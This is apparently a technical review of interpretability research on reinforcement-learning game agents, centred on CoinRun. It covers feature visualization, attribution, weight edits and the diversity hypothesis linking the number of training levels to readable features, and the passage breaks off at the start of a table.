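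The two results are compatible. Rupprecht and colleagues wanted pictures that resembled game frames, while Such and colleagues accepted a suggestive line or blob. When Such and colleagues optimized for a DQN's output neurons in Seaquest, they could not interpret the pictures either.

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) compared a CoinRun agent with GoogLeNet. The first layers of the two networks gave comparable pictures, but in an intermediate layer GoogLeNet gave detailed patterns and the CoinRun network gave featureless clouds of color. The researchers tried larger and smaller jitter. Because the clouds tended toward extreme colors, such as pure yellow or black, they tried penalizing those colors. They also changed the target, optimizing for combinations of channels or for similarity to a real frame's activations. The penalty shrank the extreme regions, but nothing they tried noticeably improved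 the pictures.

The same layer contained features that consistently responded to objects such as coins and saws, so the clouds show only that gradient-based feature visualization failed to reveal them.

### When a few pixels identify an object

"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that CoinRun requires little visual ability. If only coins contain a certain small arrangement of colored pixels, the network can detect coins by that arrangement alone. This shortcut works on every frame the game draws, but gradient-based feature visualization searches among all possible images, and the network's responses to most of those never affected its reward.

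For example, suppose that coins are the only objects with a yellow pixel to the left of a dark one. A unit adds the red and green values of the left pixel, then subtracts its blue value and all three values of the right pixel. For a coin with a left pixel of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and a right pixel of (0.2, 0.1, 0), the activation is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. If everything else in the game produces an activation below 1, the unit is a perfect coin detector. Gradient ascent pushes the left pixel to (1, 1, 0), pure yellow, and the right pixel to (0, 0, 0), black, for an activation of 2. All other pixels have zero gradient, so they remain noise. The resulting image doesn't show a coin because the unit's activation doesn't depend on roundness or size, and jitter and smoothing can't add the missing shape.

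The example also suggests that extreme colors might appear because the gradient keeps pushing a pixel in the same direction until the pixel reaches its limit. The CoinRun researchers left the cause of the clouds as an open question.

Two observations on the CoinRun agent fit this account. In one frame, ten pairings of a screen position with a feature accounted for over 80% of the total attribution to the value function, as one would expect if the network relied mostly on small groups of pixels. The network also once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose briefly from 95% to 98%.

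Agents can learn to play the Atari game Pong well without trained convolutional filters. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave agents the standard three convolutional layers with random weights, froze them, and trained only the later layers. Two of the three agents averaged more than 18 points out of a possible 21, and the third averaged 14. Three agents with trainable filters and otherwise identical settings averaged 20.6, 20.5 and 14.4. If random filters are nearly good enough, reward provides little pressure to shape them into detectors of paddles and balls. The result doesn't show what ordinary agents learn, though, because a network may develop elaborate filters it doesn't need.

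If a narrow range of training images causes the failure, training on a wider range should help. The CoinRun researchers tested this by retraining the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites. They also added noise to the images, both independently at each pixel and in correlated patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes the network to images altered to mislead it. None of these changes improved the visualizations.

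This result counts against the simplest form of the account, in which any added visual variety should help. The researchers reply that even with random sprites, small arrangements of pixels may still be enough to play the game. Variety would then matter relative to the demands of the task, since varied images do not force a network to learn shapes if it can succeed without them. This is reasonable, but it makes the account impossible to refute unless someone can measure a game's visual demands independently of how its visualizations turn out.

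GoogLeNet was trained on different images from the CoinRun agent, but it is also much larger and learned from labels instead of rewards. One could test whether the reward signal matters by training the CoinRun network to label objects in CoinRun frames, without reinforcement learning. If its visualizations were also clouds, the cause would be the images or the network's small size, not the reward signal.

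### Using real frames instead

Dataset examples avoid the problem because they use only images that the agent encounters, on which the shortcuts work. The patch finder of Such and colleagues runs recorded observations through the network, sorts them by a filter's highest activation and cuts out the part of the screen that produced it. In a Rainbow agent trained on Seaquest, one first-layer filter always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, perhaps as a reference point for locating other things. Another responded to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter when it ran low.

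The CoinRun researchers grouped channels that tend to be active together, using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. They then collected the patches that most strongly activated each pattern. The patches formed recognizable groups for most of the 16 patterns displayed, but some patterns had double labels, such as "Velocity info or left edge of screen".

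Such mixtures arise partly because CoinRun frames have a fixed layout. The agent is always in the center, and the squares that encode its speed are always in the top left corner. A feature can therefore represent one thing in the corner and something unrelated elsewhere without ambiguity. Photographs seldom allow this because objects can appear anywhere.

The researchers therefore chose dataset examples separately for each screen position. They took the observation that activated the feature most strongly there, limited how often they reused an observation, and assembled the patches into one picture. For the coin feature, the left half of the picture was mostly blank because coins never appear there. The top left corner contained white squares, which showed that the feature also responded when the agent was moving right at full speed. The researchers could easily have missed this second role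 in a list of the strongest patches.

If coins always appear beside a certain kind of wall, however, the best patches will contain both and won't show which one the feature detects. Dataset examples also cover only the situations the agent gets into, so they are less useful when the agent plays badly.

### Searching inside a generator of game frames

Rupprecht and colleagues kept the optimization but confined it to plausible frames. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder f compresses a frame s into a probability distribution over codes of 100 numbers, and the decoder g turns a code drawn from that distribution into a frame ŝ. They trained it on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play to minimize

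L(s) = Lₚ(s) + ηLₐ(s) + λKL(f(s), N(0, I)).

The first term, Lₚ, is the squared difference between s and ŝ, with each pixel weighted by its share of the agent's saliency. Without these weights, the generator tends to leave out small objects. A ball of four pixels fills less than 0.06% of an 84 × 84 frame, so omitting it barely increases the unweighted error. The weights come from guided backpropagation, whose maps Adebayo and colleagues found insensitive to a network's parameters. Rupprecht and colleagues accept this method because they use it only to choose which pixels the generator should reconstruct most accurately, not to explain the agent.

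The second term, Lₐ = ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖², penalizes differences between the agent's outputs A on the real frame s and the reconstructed frame ŝ. The last term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a later search can start from a random code. The weights η and λ are 0.001 and 0.0001.

The researcher finds a frame of interest by adjusting the latent code instead of the pixels. The target can be a high value for one action, a low value for even the best action, or a large gap between the best and worst actions. A penalty keeps the code in the region where the decoder produces sensible frames.

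Rupprecht and colleagues tested the generator by letting agents play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions, plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions, saliency weights only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions, all terms | 14 | 109 | 31 |

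In Pong, the agent lost without the added terms and played at full strength with them. In Atlantis, even the plain autoencoder was nearly good enough. In Q*bert, the agent scored less than half its normal total with every version, so its responses to generated frames are a poor guide to its responses to real ones. A generator that works for one Atari game may not work for another, even when its images look good.

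Good-looking images are also weak evidence because the generator produced reasonable frames of Montezuma's Revenge even though the DQN had not learned a meaningful policy for that game. Their realism must have come from the generator, which is the risk that *Feature Visualization* describes for learned priors.

The method did lead to discoveries that Rupprecht and colleagues confirmed by other means. In Seaquest, they searched for frames in which each action had a high value, and many of these frames showed the submarine low on oxygen. This makes sense for moving up, since the submarine refills at the surface, but it also happened for every other action. They inferred that the agent had not learned to resurface, and when they watched it play, suffocation was the main cause of death. Watching the agent could have revealed the flaw without a generator, and they acknowledge that the training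 frames contained the evidence, but reviewing a handful of generated frames was quicker.

They also trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then generated states in which the agent expected little future reward. These states contained cars, traffic lights and intersections, but never an imminent collision with a person. From this they predicted that the agent would not avoid pedestrians, and it did run them over in a second simulator, where they looked at their phones and stepped into the road. However, the generator had learned from the agent's own experience, in which such collisions were rare or absent, so it may have been unable to draw one regardless of how the agent would have valued it. The test in the second simulator is therefore the real evidence that the agent had not learned to avoid pedestrians.

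Later generators have had similar trouble. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generates single color frames that people can read, then copies each one four times to fill the agent's input, which removes all motion. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) includes a comparison on Pong in which GANterfactual-RL's frames contained several balls and two paddles on one side. Although that paper proposes a rival method, these frames are clearly wrong for Pong.

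Visualizing what an agent with memory responds to requires whole sequences of frames. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, point out that such agents may also use the environment as a memory, and that gradients cannot pass through an ordinary game from one frame back to the action that caused it. They propose using a generator that imitates the game over time. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft that applies this idea to CoinRun, reports that most single neurons in the agent's memory remained hard to interpret, although combinations of neurons looked more meaningful. The researchers replaced the game's backgrounds with black to help the generator, but some generated sequences still continued after the agent reached the coin. CaveFlyer, a Procgen game with richer dynamics, seemed too complex for a generator of that size to imitate.

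So visual regularity may make an unconstrained search fail by letting the agent rely on shortcuts, but help a search that uses a generator by making the game's frames easier for the generator to learn.

### The same screens with different algorithms

Such and colleagues found that agents that played the same game were not equally hard to visualize, so simple images can't be the whole explanation. In Seaquest, the input they optimized for a Rainbow output seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed, while the inputs for DQN outputs were unreadable. This may be partly because a DQN output is an expected total of future reward, while a Rainbow output is the probability that the total falls in a certain range. The Rainbow output they chose was for a low range, so the image shows what makes a low-reward outcome likely.

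Such and colleagues found a submarine neuron in an Ape-X agent but not in evolved agents. This is a better comparison because it does not depend on synthetic images. They noticed the neuron in videos of the network's activations, and the patch finder confirmed that it responded most strongly to submarines. Activations in the evolved agents seemed more spread out.

But in every run, the evolved agents dived to the bottom and shot at fish until the oxygen ran out. An agent that stays at the bottom has less need to track the submarine's depth, so the missing submarine neuron could result from this behavior rather than from evolution. Agents trained with A2C, which uses gradients, did the same, so looking for a submarine neuron in them would help separate the two explanations.

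### Perceptual demand as a predictor

If shortcuts cause the failure, a measure of how much vision a game requires should predict where feature visualization works. One candidate is the number of neurons, out of 64 in the first trained layer, that became active in Norton's frozen networks. With some randomness in the game, this number was 5 to 11 for Pong, 17 to 25 for Breakout and 42 for Space Invaders. Deleting the active neurons reduced the Pong agents to the level of random play. In agents with trainable filters, between 49 and 64 neurons were active in every game, so the count from an ordinary agent doesn't provide this information.

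The count of active neurons seems to track what the agent needs to play, which is the relevant quantity here. In Freeway, only 2 to 5 neurons became active, although Norton estimates that the game has 10 to 15 state variables, more than Pong. Pressing "up" in every frame earns about 65% of the best possible reward without any vision, so most of what is on the screen hardly matters. However, the count covers only four games, with a single frozen agent for Space Invaders, and it reflects both visual demands and the difficulty of choosing actions.

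Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, separate the two. They trained agents on each of the 16 Procgen games with three kinds of input. One was the ordinary image, another a mask that mostly just separates objects from background, and the last a mask that labels each type of object. If A is the area under an agent's learning curve on new levels, the perceptual challenge φ is the average relative gain from the two masks:

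φ = ½[(A_objects − A_image)/A_image + (A_types − A_image)/A_image].

With areas of 0.4 for the image, 0.5 for the object mask and 0.6 for the type mask, φ is ½(0.25 + 0.5) = 0.375. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the lowest of the 16 games gets 0 and the highest gets 1. To validate the measure, they gave agents a separate network that had learned to pick out moving objects. Across seven games, this network helped more in games with higher φ, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

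By this measure, CoinRun is one of the perceptually hard games, while Leaper and Bigfish are easy. This is consistent with the claim that CoinRun requires little visual ability, because φ measures how much an agent gains when someone else finds the objects for it, not how complex its own features must become. A shortcut made of a few pixels may be hard to discover from reward alone and still be simple once the network has learned it. The scale is also relative, so "hard" means hard for a Procgen game. Features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, did not help the agents learn, which suggests that even the hard games do not require the kind of vision that photographs do.

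The first evidence therefore counts against φ as a predictor of legible visualizations, because a game with a high φ produced only clouds of color. But this is only one game, and the CoinRun researchers used its original version instead of the Procgen one. A fuller test would be easy because they released networks trained on all 16 Procgen games. Someone could run the same visualization on each network and check whether the pictures become more readable as φ rises.

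## How the number of training levels changes what can be read in a CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues used attribution and dataset examples to find readable features in the CoinRun agent whose feature visualizations came out as clouds of color. They then found that these features depended on how many levels the agent had trained on. With the same network design, algorithm and artwork, agents trained on 100 levels completed their training levels as reliably as agents trained on 100,000 did. But raters judged only about a fifth of the features readable in the 100-level agents, compared with more than four fifths in the 100,000-level agents.

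In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) designed CoinRun with one fixed reward, for reaching the coin. If that reward counts as 1, the value function V is the probability of finishing the level, discounted by the time it will take. Hilton and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so an agent certain to finish in t steps has V = 0.999^t, which is 0.90 with 100 steps to go and 0.61 with 500. V therefore reflects how dangerous the situation is and how far away the coin is.

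### From a hidden layer to the value function

Hilton and colleagues split the network at a hidden layer, writing the value output as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is the layer's activations on observation x and F is the rest of the network up to that output. They attributed V to these activations instead of to pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which does the same with an image classifier, explains that the meaning of a single pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it, while a hidden layer may already contain something like a "floppy ear" detector.

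Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the attribution method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). With a = A(x), the attribution is a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα, which has one entry for each channel at each position. The entries add up to V(x) − F(0). To see why, let g(α) = F(αa), the value output when every activation is scaled by α. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ aᵢ ∂F/∂aᵢ, with the derivatives taken at αa. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = V(x) − F(0) on the left and the sum of the attribution's entries on the right.

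Suppose the layer had only two activations, c for a coin and s for a saw, and F = 0.5 + 0.4c − 0.3cs. F is 0.5 when both are zero and 0.6 when both are one, so the attributions must sum to +0.10. Along the path, where c = s = α, the gradient for the coin is 0.4 − 0.3α, which averages 0.25, and the gradient for the saw is −0.3α, which averages −0.15. Each activation changes by 1, so these averages are the attributions, and they sum to +0.10. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the endpoint would instead give +0.10 for the coin and −0.30 for the saw, a total of −0.20, although the value increased.

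Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. In the example, this gives +0.235 and −0.165, a total of 0.07 instead of 0.10. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, and more if the attributions do not add up to roughly the right difference. The CoinRun attributions are therefore approximate, but this error is more likely to change their sizes than to make a coin look like a saw.

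The result also depends on the starting point, or baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, such as a black image for a classifier. Setting all activations to zero meets the first condition, because a channel at zero has detected nothing, but not the second, because F(0) was about as large as the average value of V. The attributions therefore explain why the agent's prospects are better or worse than usual, which is why Hilton and colleagues call positive attribution "good news" and negative attribution "bad news".

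A zero baseline also means that an activation of zero always gets an attribution of zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes this problem for black pixels, which get no attribution even in a picture of a blackbird. For the same reason, when a saw detector in CoinRun stays at zero over a clear stretch of floor, its attribution can't show that the absence of saws is good for the agent.

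Attributions that add up to the correct total may still divide it in a questionable way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁. Another method switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

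They also argued that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this argument relied on a theorem about functions that never decrease, although a neural network's output can decrease, and that the claim requires an additional axiom. The proof that the parts add up still holds, but it holds for every path, so it does not favor the straight line Hilton and colleagues used.

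### Grouping the channels into object detectors

The layer they studied had 32 channels, each with an activation at every position, which is too much to inspect frame by frame. They reduced it with non-negative matrix factorization, which they had also used to group activations for dataset examples, but here they applied it to the attributions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that factorizing activations preserves what the network detected, while factorizing attributions preserves what produced the output. A detector for the left end of a platform may be very active without affecting V, and only factorizing attributions would leave it out.

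Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for a few thousand observations and arranged them in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel. They then approximated M as WH, where W and H have no negative entries. Each row of H is a direction v in channel space, and the matching column of W shows how strongly that direction contributed at each position. Because attributions can be negative, they split M into its positive and negative parts and stacked one below the other. This lets the same direction describe a saw whether the saw raises or lowers V in a given frame.

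Most of the directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so in practice the factorization mainly selected the important channels. When four directions were used, one corresponded to saws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to both enemies moving right and the agent itself. Hilton and colleagues gave each direction a color and drew its attribution over every frame of an episode, with dataset examples as a legend. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had computed new groups for every image, but Hilton and colleagues used one set for the whole game so that each color kept its meaning from frame to frame.

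### Failures and false alarms

They used these pictures to study levels that the agent failed. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw and hid it while the agent was in the air. By the time the saw reappeared, the agent had drifted too far right to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy. The network receives one frame at a time and has no memory, so it can't track a saw that is hidden. Chance also played a part, because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the method can explain a failure.

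To find errors in the value function V, Hilton and colleagues looked for steps that turned out much better or worse than V had predicted. The prediction error at a single step is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward and γ the discount factor. Generalized advantage estimation, also used in PPO training, sums these errors from step t onward, multiplying the one k steps later by (γλ)^k, here with λ = 0.95. If V jumps for one frame and then returns, it produces one large positive error and one large negative error.

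The search found the background shape that the network mistook for a coin, and also a case where it mistook the agent for a saw. The agent, drawn in gray-blue, was crouching against a mottled background, and V fell from 94% to 85% for one step. A real saw was also in view, but most of the saw feature's negative attribution was on the agent. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

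The attributions are harder to trust in frames like these. In the frame with the false saw, most features had a lot of both positive and negative attribution, and a significant part of the total attribution lay outside the directions the factorization found. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the factorization gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames have little influence on it. They also found that attributions in ordinary frames sometimes had the wrong sign.

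### Blinding the agent to saws

The weight edits tested the labels quantitatively. The filters of the next layer contain a 32 × 32 matrix of weights for each of 25 neighboring positions. Hilton and colleagues multiplied each matrix by the projection matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², so that the next layer received nothing along the feature's direction v. Because v was close to a single channel, this roughly set the weights applied to that channel to zero. The pooling step between the two layers handles each channel separately, so it does not spread the saw signal to other channels.

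They made one edit for saws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited for saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
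| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The enemy edit was less specific than the saw edit, because deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 12 levels to 97. This may be due to how the game works rather than to the edit. Enemies turn around, so an agent that fails to avoid an approaching enemy may collide with it just after it turns.

The saw edit had only about two fifths of the effect of making the saws invisible. Hilton and colleagues raised this to about half by repeating the procedure, but could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. The remaining saw detection therefore probably relies on features that the agent also uses for other purposes. Their earlier factorization of the activations included one candidate, a direction that responded to either saws or platforms.

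### The one legible layer

All of these results come from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues found it much harder to identify interpretable features in the other four. The earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorized color arrangements, and the later ones responded to mixtures of several objects that were hard to decipher.

This pattern matches what the level generator varies. The generator rearranges walls, boxes, saws and enemies in every level, so the agent meets each kind of object in many settings. But it builds every level from the same few visual patterns, and the rules never change. The third layer locates objects, which are the part of the game with the most variety.

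Another possible explanation is that each unit in the third layer depends on an area of the image that is the right size for detecting one object at a time, whatever the levels are like. If the filters move one pixel at a time, the published filter sizes imply that a first-layer unit depends on a square 7 pixels wide. The squares for the next three layers are 16, 24 and 42 pixels wide, and a fifth-layer unit can depend on the entire 64-pixel-wide image. The size of the area can't be the full explanation, however, because the third layer became hard to read when Hilton and colleagues reduced the number of levels.

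The network's depth also affected how easily its features could be interpreted. Hilton and colleagues started from IMPALA, a common design for game-playing agents, and cut its convolutional layers from 12 to five, which gathered the object features into the third layer. A likely reason is that a shallower network has fewer layers over which to build up a saw detector.

Hilton and colleagues changed other parts of the design as well:

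- They removed the residual connections, which let information skip layers.
- They used more dense layers, to leave more room for processing that is not visual.
- They replaced the pooling operation with a smoother one and stopped its windows from overlapping, which avoids grid patterns in the gradients.

They judged that the number of convolutional layers mattered most, but they did not rate features at different network depths as they did for different numbers of training levels. The smaller network also seemed to need larger batches of experience to play as well as the original. How easy a CoinRun agent is to interpret therefore depends on its architecture, and the clearest results come from a network that its designers had adapted for interpretability.

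### The diversity hypothesis

From these observations, Hilton and colleagues formulated the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. In CoinRun, these levels would be small visual patterns, objects, and the rules that govern how objects behave.

Their argument for "only if" is that people can interpret a feature only if it is general. A detector that responds to saws wherever they appear has a short description, but a feature that responds to a few unrelated details from particular levels does not, even if it predicts success on those levels. When there are few levels, features of the second kind work as well as saw detectors, so nothing in training favors the general solution.

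They do not claim that "if" holds strictly. The objects in a game could vary endlessly without the network learning to detect them if they did not affect the reward, so a feature must also be relevant to the task. They claim that diversity usually produces interpretable features in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what prevents a network from generalizing. This assumes that a network that generalizes will do so with features people recognize, which does not follow from the argument about memorization.

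The hypothesis is hard to test at the low and high levels of abstraction because CoinRun offers no simple way to vary diversity gradually at those levels. Random sprites did not make gradient-based feature visualization work, which led Hilton and colleagues to suggest measuring diversity relative to what the task requires. The number of layouts is much easier to control.

### Training on 100 to 100,000 levels

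Hilton and colleagues first trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels and made the same kind of attribution pictures for it. This agent's V rose smoothly through each level, and the features that contributed to it responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. They concluded that the network had probably memorized the number of steps left in each level.

The definition of V makes this plausible. If an agent almost never fails, V ≈ 0.999^t, where t is the number of steps left, so the network has to predict almost nothing except t. With only 100 training levels, it can use a piece of scenery to identify the level and how far the agent has gone. That scenery doesn't help on new levels, where the network has to predict V from cues that are useful in every level.

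They then trained two agents for each of seven different numbers of training levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features per agent. The table shows the average success rate of the two agents and, in the last column, the average of the four ratings. These averages are calculated here from the published figures.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Researcher 1, runs 1 and 2 | Researcher 2, runs 1 and 2 | Average rated interpretable |
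|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% | 84% |

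The agents all performed almost perfectly on the levels they had trained on, so skill on those levels can't explain the difference in ratings. Not every network performs this well. In the 2019 study, Cobbe and colleagues trained the small three-layer network common in Atari research on 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and its success on its training levels fell from 99% to 89% as the number of levels increased. A comparison of that network's features could not have separated the effect of the number of levels from the effect of playing skill.

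Most of the change occurs between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. The average rating rises from 14% to 68%, while the failure rate on new levels falls from 26% to 2.5%. Agents in other games stop overfitting in roughly the same range. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Somewhere in this range, memorizing landmarks for every level may become harder than learning to recognize a saw.

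The number of training levels at which features become interpretable probably depends on the network as well as the game. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, the IMPALA network in the 2019 study completed 96% of new levels, while the small network completed only 78%. If features become interpretable when memorization stops working, the two architectures could need very different numbers of levels. A rule such as "10,000 levels are enough" would then be unreliable even within CoinRun.

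### How far to trust the ratings

The two researchers disagreed most about the first agent trained on 100 levels, which one rated 52.5% and the other 8.75%. Every rating is a multiple of 1.25%, as if each came from 80 yes-or-no judgments, so a gap this large probably reflects different standards rather than a few borderline cases. But neither researcher was simply more lenient, since at 10,000 levels one rated the first run much higher and the other rated the second higher. Without the 52.5% rating, the average at 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, so the apparent dip to 13% at 300 levels means little.

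The overall trend is much larger than this disagreement. The lowest of the 12 ratings for 10,000 levels or more (53.75%) is just above the highest of the 16 ratings for 3,000 levels or fewer (52.5%). With two agents per setting, the finer details of the curve are uncertain, including whether it levels off after 30,000 levels.

Hilton and colleagues name two flaws in their procedure. They hid the number of levels from the raters, but raters could guess from a smooth graph of the value function that an agent had memorized its levels. Raters who expected such agents to be hard to interpret might have judged them more harshly. The researchers also found the work tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which biases the results toward a clear trend. They describe the results as "primarily illustrative".

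The interpretability ratings may partly measure generalization. The raters counted a feature against an agent if it used background objects, because these were not supposed to affect V. But an agent that has memorized 100 levels may use a piece of scenery to estimate how many steps remain, and an attribution to that scenery would then be correct. The raters could have judged such a feature uninterpretable because it was useless for the general task, even if someone could describe exactly what it responded to. Some of the agreement between the ratings and success on new levels may therefore follow from the rating criteria.

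The evidence that legibility rises with the number of training levels rests on people's judgments. Hilton and colleagues confirmed some feature labels by editing the agent, but they edited only the one trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Editing agents trained on fewer levels would avoid much of this reliance on judgment. Researchers could describe what a feature does in an agent trained on 100 levels, predict which levels the agent would fail without it, and then delete the feature to test the prediction.

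### Diversity or generalization

Even if the ratings are accurate, the experiment doesn't show whether varied experience or better generalization made the features more legible, because training on more levels increased both. Success on new levels and the ratings also didn't rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success increased by 11 points with no clear improvement in the ratings. Between 10,000 and 30,000, success increased by little more than one point, while the average rating increased by 17. Legible features might appear only when an agent generalizes very well, or they might depend directly on variety and continue to improve after success has nearly peaked.

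The 2019 study suggests a way to separate these explanations. With the number of training levels fixed at 500, Cobbe and colleagues improved success on new levels by penalizing large weights, randomly switching off units during training, covering parts of the image with colored rectangles, or normalizing the activations. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped even more. Researchers could rate the features of agents trained with and without these techniques on the same 500 levels. If generalization is what matters, the ratings should rise with success on new levels. Random actions would be a less clean test, since they also take the agent to parts of a level it would otherwise never visit.

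Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They raise the possibility that a sufficiently large network could develop interpretable features even without diverse training. In some other settings, performance on new data gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves again as the network grows larger. If very large CoinRun networks trained on a few hundred levels followed this pattern and developed interpretable features, the "only if" half of the hypothesis would be false.

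## Later evidence on level memorization in procedurally generated games

A non-exhaustive literature search found no direct replication of the 2020 experiment in which agents trained on more CoinRun levels had more readable features. *Understanding RL Vision* left open whether the diversity hypothesis holds in other settings. The ratings could be repeated without training new agents, because the researchers released the agents trained on each number of levels and the interfaces the raters used.

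A few later studies come close to testing how the number of training levels affects interpretability. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied saliency methods to five agents in procedurally generated environments, but compared learning algorithms rather than numbers of levels. *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used saliency maps to compare experts trained on one Procgen level each with a student network that learned from the experts on 50 levels. The student also learned by a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of levels. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) compared agents trained on 200 or 500 levels with agents trained on 100,000, but it reports their scores on new levels, not whether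 their features were interpretable.

The usual Procgen setup may discourage the experiment because it fixes the number of training levels at 200 in easy mode. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), for example, uses 200 levels in each of eight games. If other games behave like CoinRun, where few features were readable at 100 or 300 levels, a standard Procgen agent is unusually hard to interpret.

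The indirect evidence concerns three claims that are easy to merge:

- More training levels improve scores on new levels.
- More training levels reduce what a network retains about which level it is in.
- More training levels make features readable.

Only the claim about readable features is the diversity hypothesis.

### More levels and better generalization

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels of several games. In every game, the gap between scores on training levels and scores on new levels shrank substantially as the number of training levels grew, while training scores fell only slightly.

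In one exception, *Witness* (2026) trained agents on puzzle games with fixed levels and found that their gains carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules. The performance gap between the training levels and unseen layouts did not grow as training continued, so the researchers concluded that they could concentrate on varying the rules.

Extra levels can also fail to help if they are the wrong kind. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, built a grid world in which the agent sees only nearby tiles. Green moss is more common near the goal, and orange lava far from it. Agents trained on 512 fixed levels solved 77% of new ones. The paper's method, data-regularised environment design (DRED), adds levels from a generator trained to imitate the original 512, and it raised this figure to 95%. Agents trained on randomly generated levels solved only 49%, despite the variety of those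 levels, probably because moss and lava no longer indicated where the goal was.

### Guessing the level from a hidden layer

A gap in scores shows that an agent has overfitted but not what its network has stored. To find out, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They then trained a linear probe on the last layer shared by the policy and the value function. The probe uses the activations for one frame to predict which of the 200 levels the frame came from. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

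They also expressed the result as mutual information, the amount that the activations h reveal about the level i:

I = ln 200 + average of ln p(i|h),

where p(i|h) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct level. If it gives every level 1/200, the average is −5.30 and I is zero. If it always gives the correct level a probability of 0.5, I is 5.30 − 0.69 = 4.61. Complete certainty gives the maximum, 5.30. A linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

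The classifier identified the correct level 49% of the time, averaged over the 16 games. Across games and training methods, the amount of information about the level had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalization gap.

The training methods differed in how they chose the next level to practice on. One favored levels on which the value function made large errors, which might discourage memorization. For example, two CoinRun levels might contain the same stretch of floor, with the coin 100 steps away in one and 500 in the other. With the discount factor of 0.999, the correct values are 0.90 and 0.61. A network that can't tell the levels apart does best by predicting about 0.76 for both, while one that recognizes each level from its background can predict both values exactly. A very small error is therefore a sign of memorization, and favoring large errors gives the agent less practice on levels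 it has memorized.

Another method directly favored levels that were hard for the classifier to identify. The table gives scores as a percentage of the score that agents trained with uniform sampling achieved on new levels.

| How training chose levels | Level identified correctly | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
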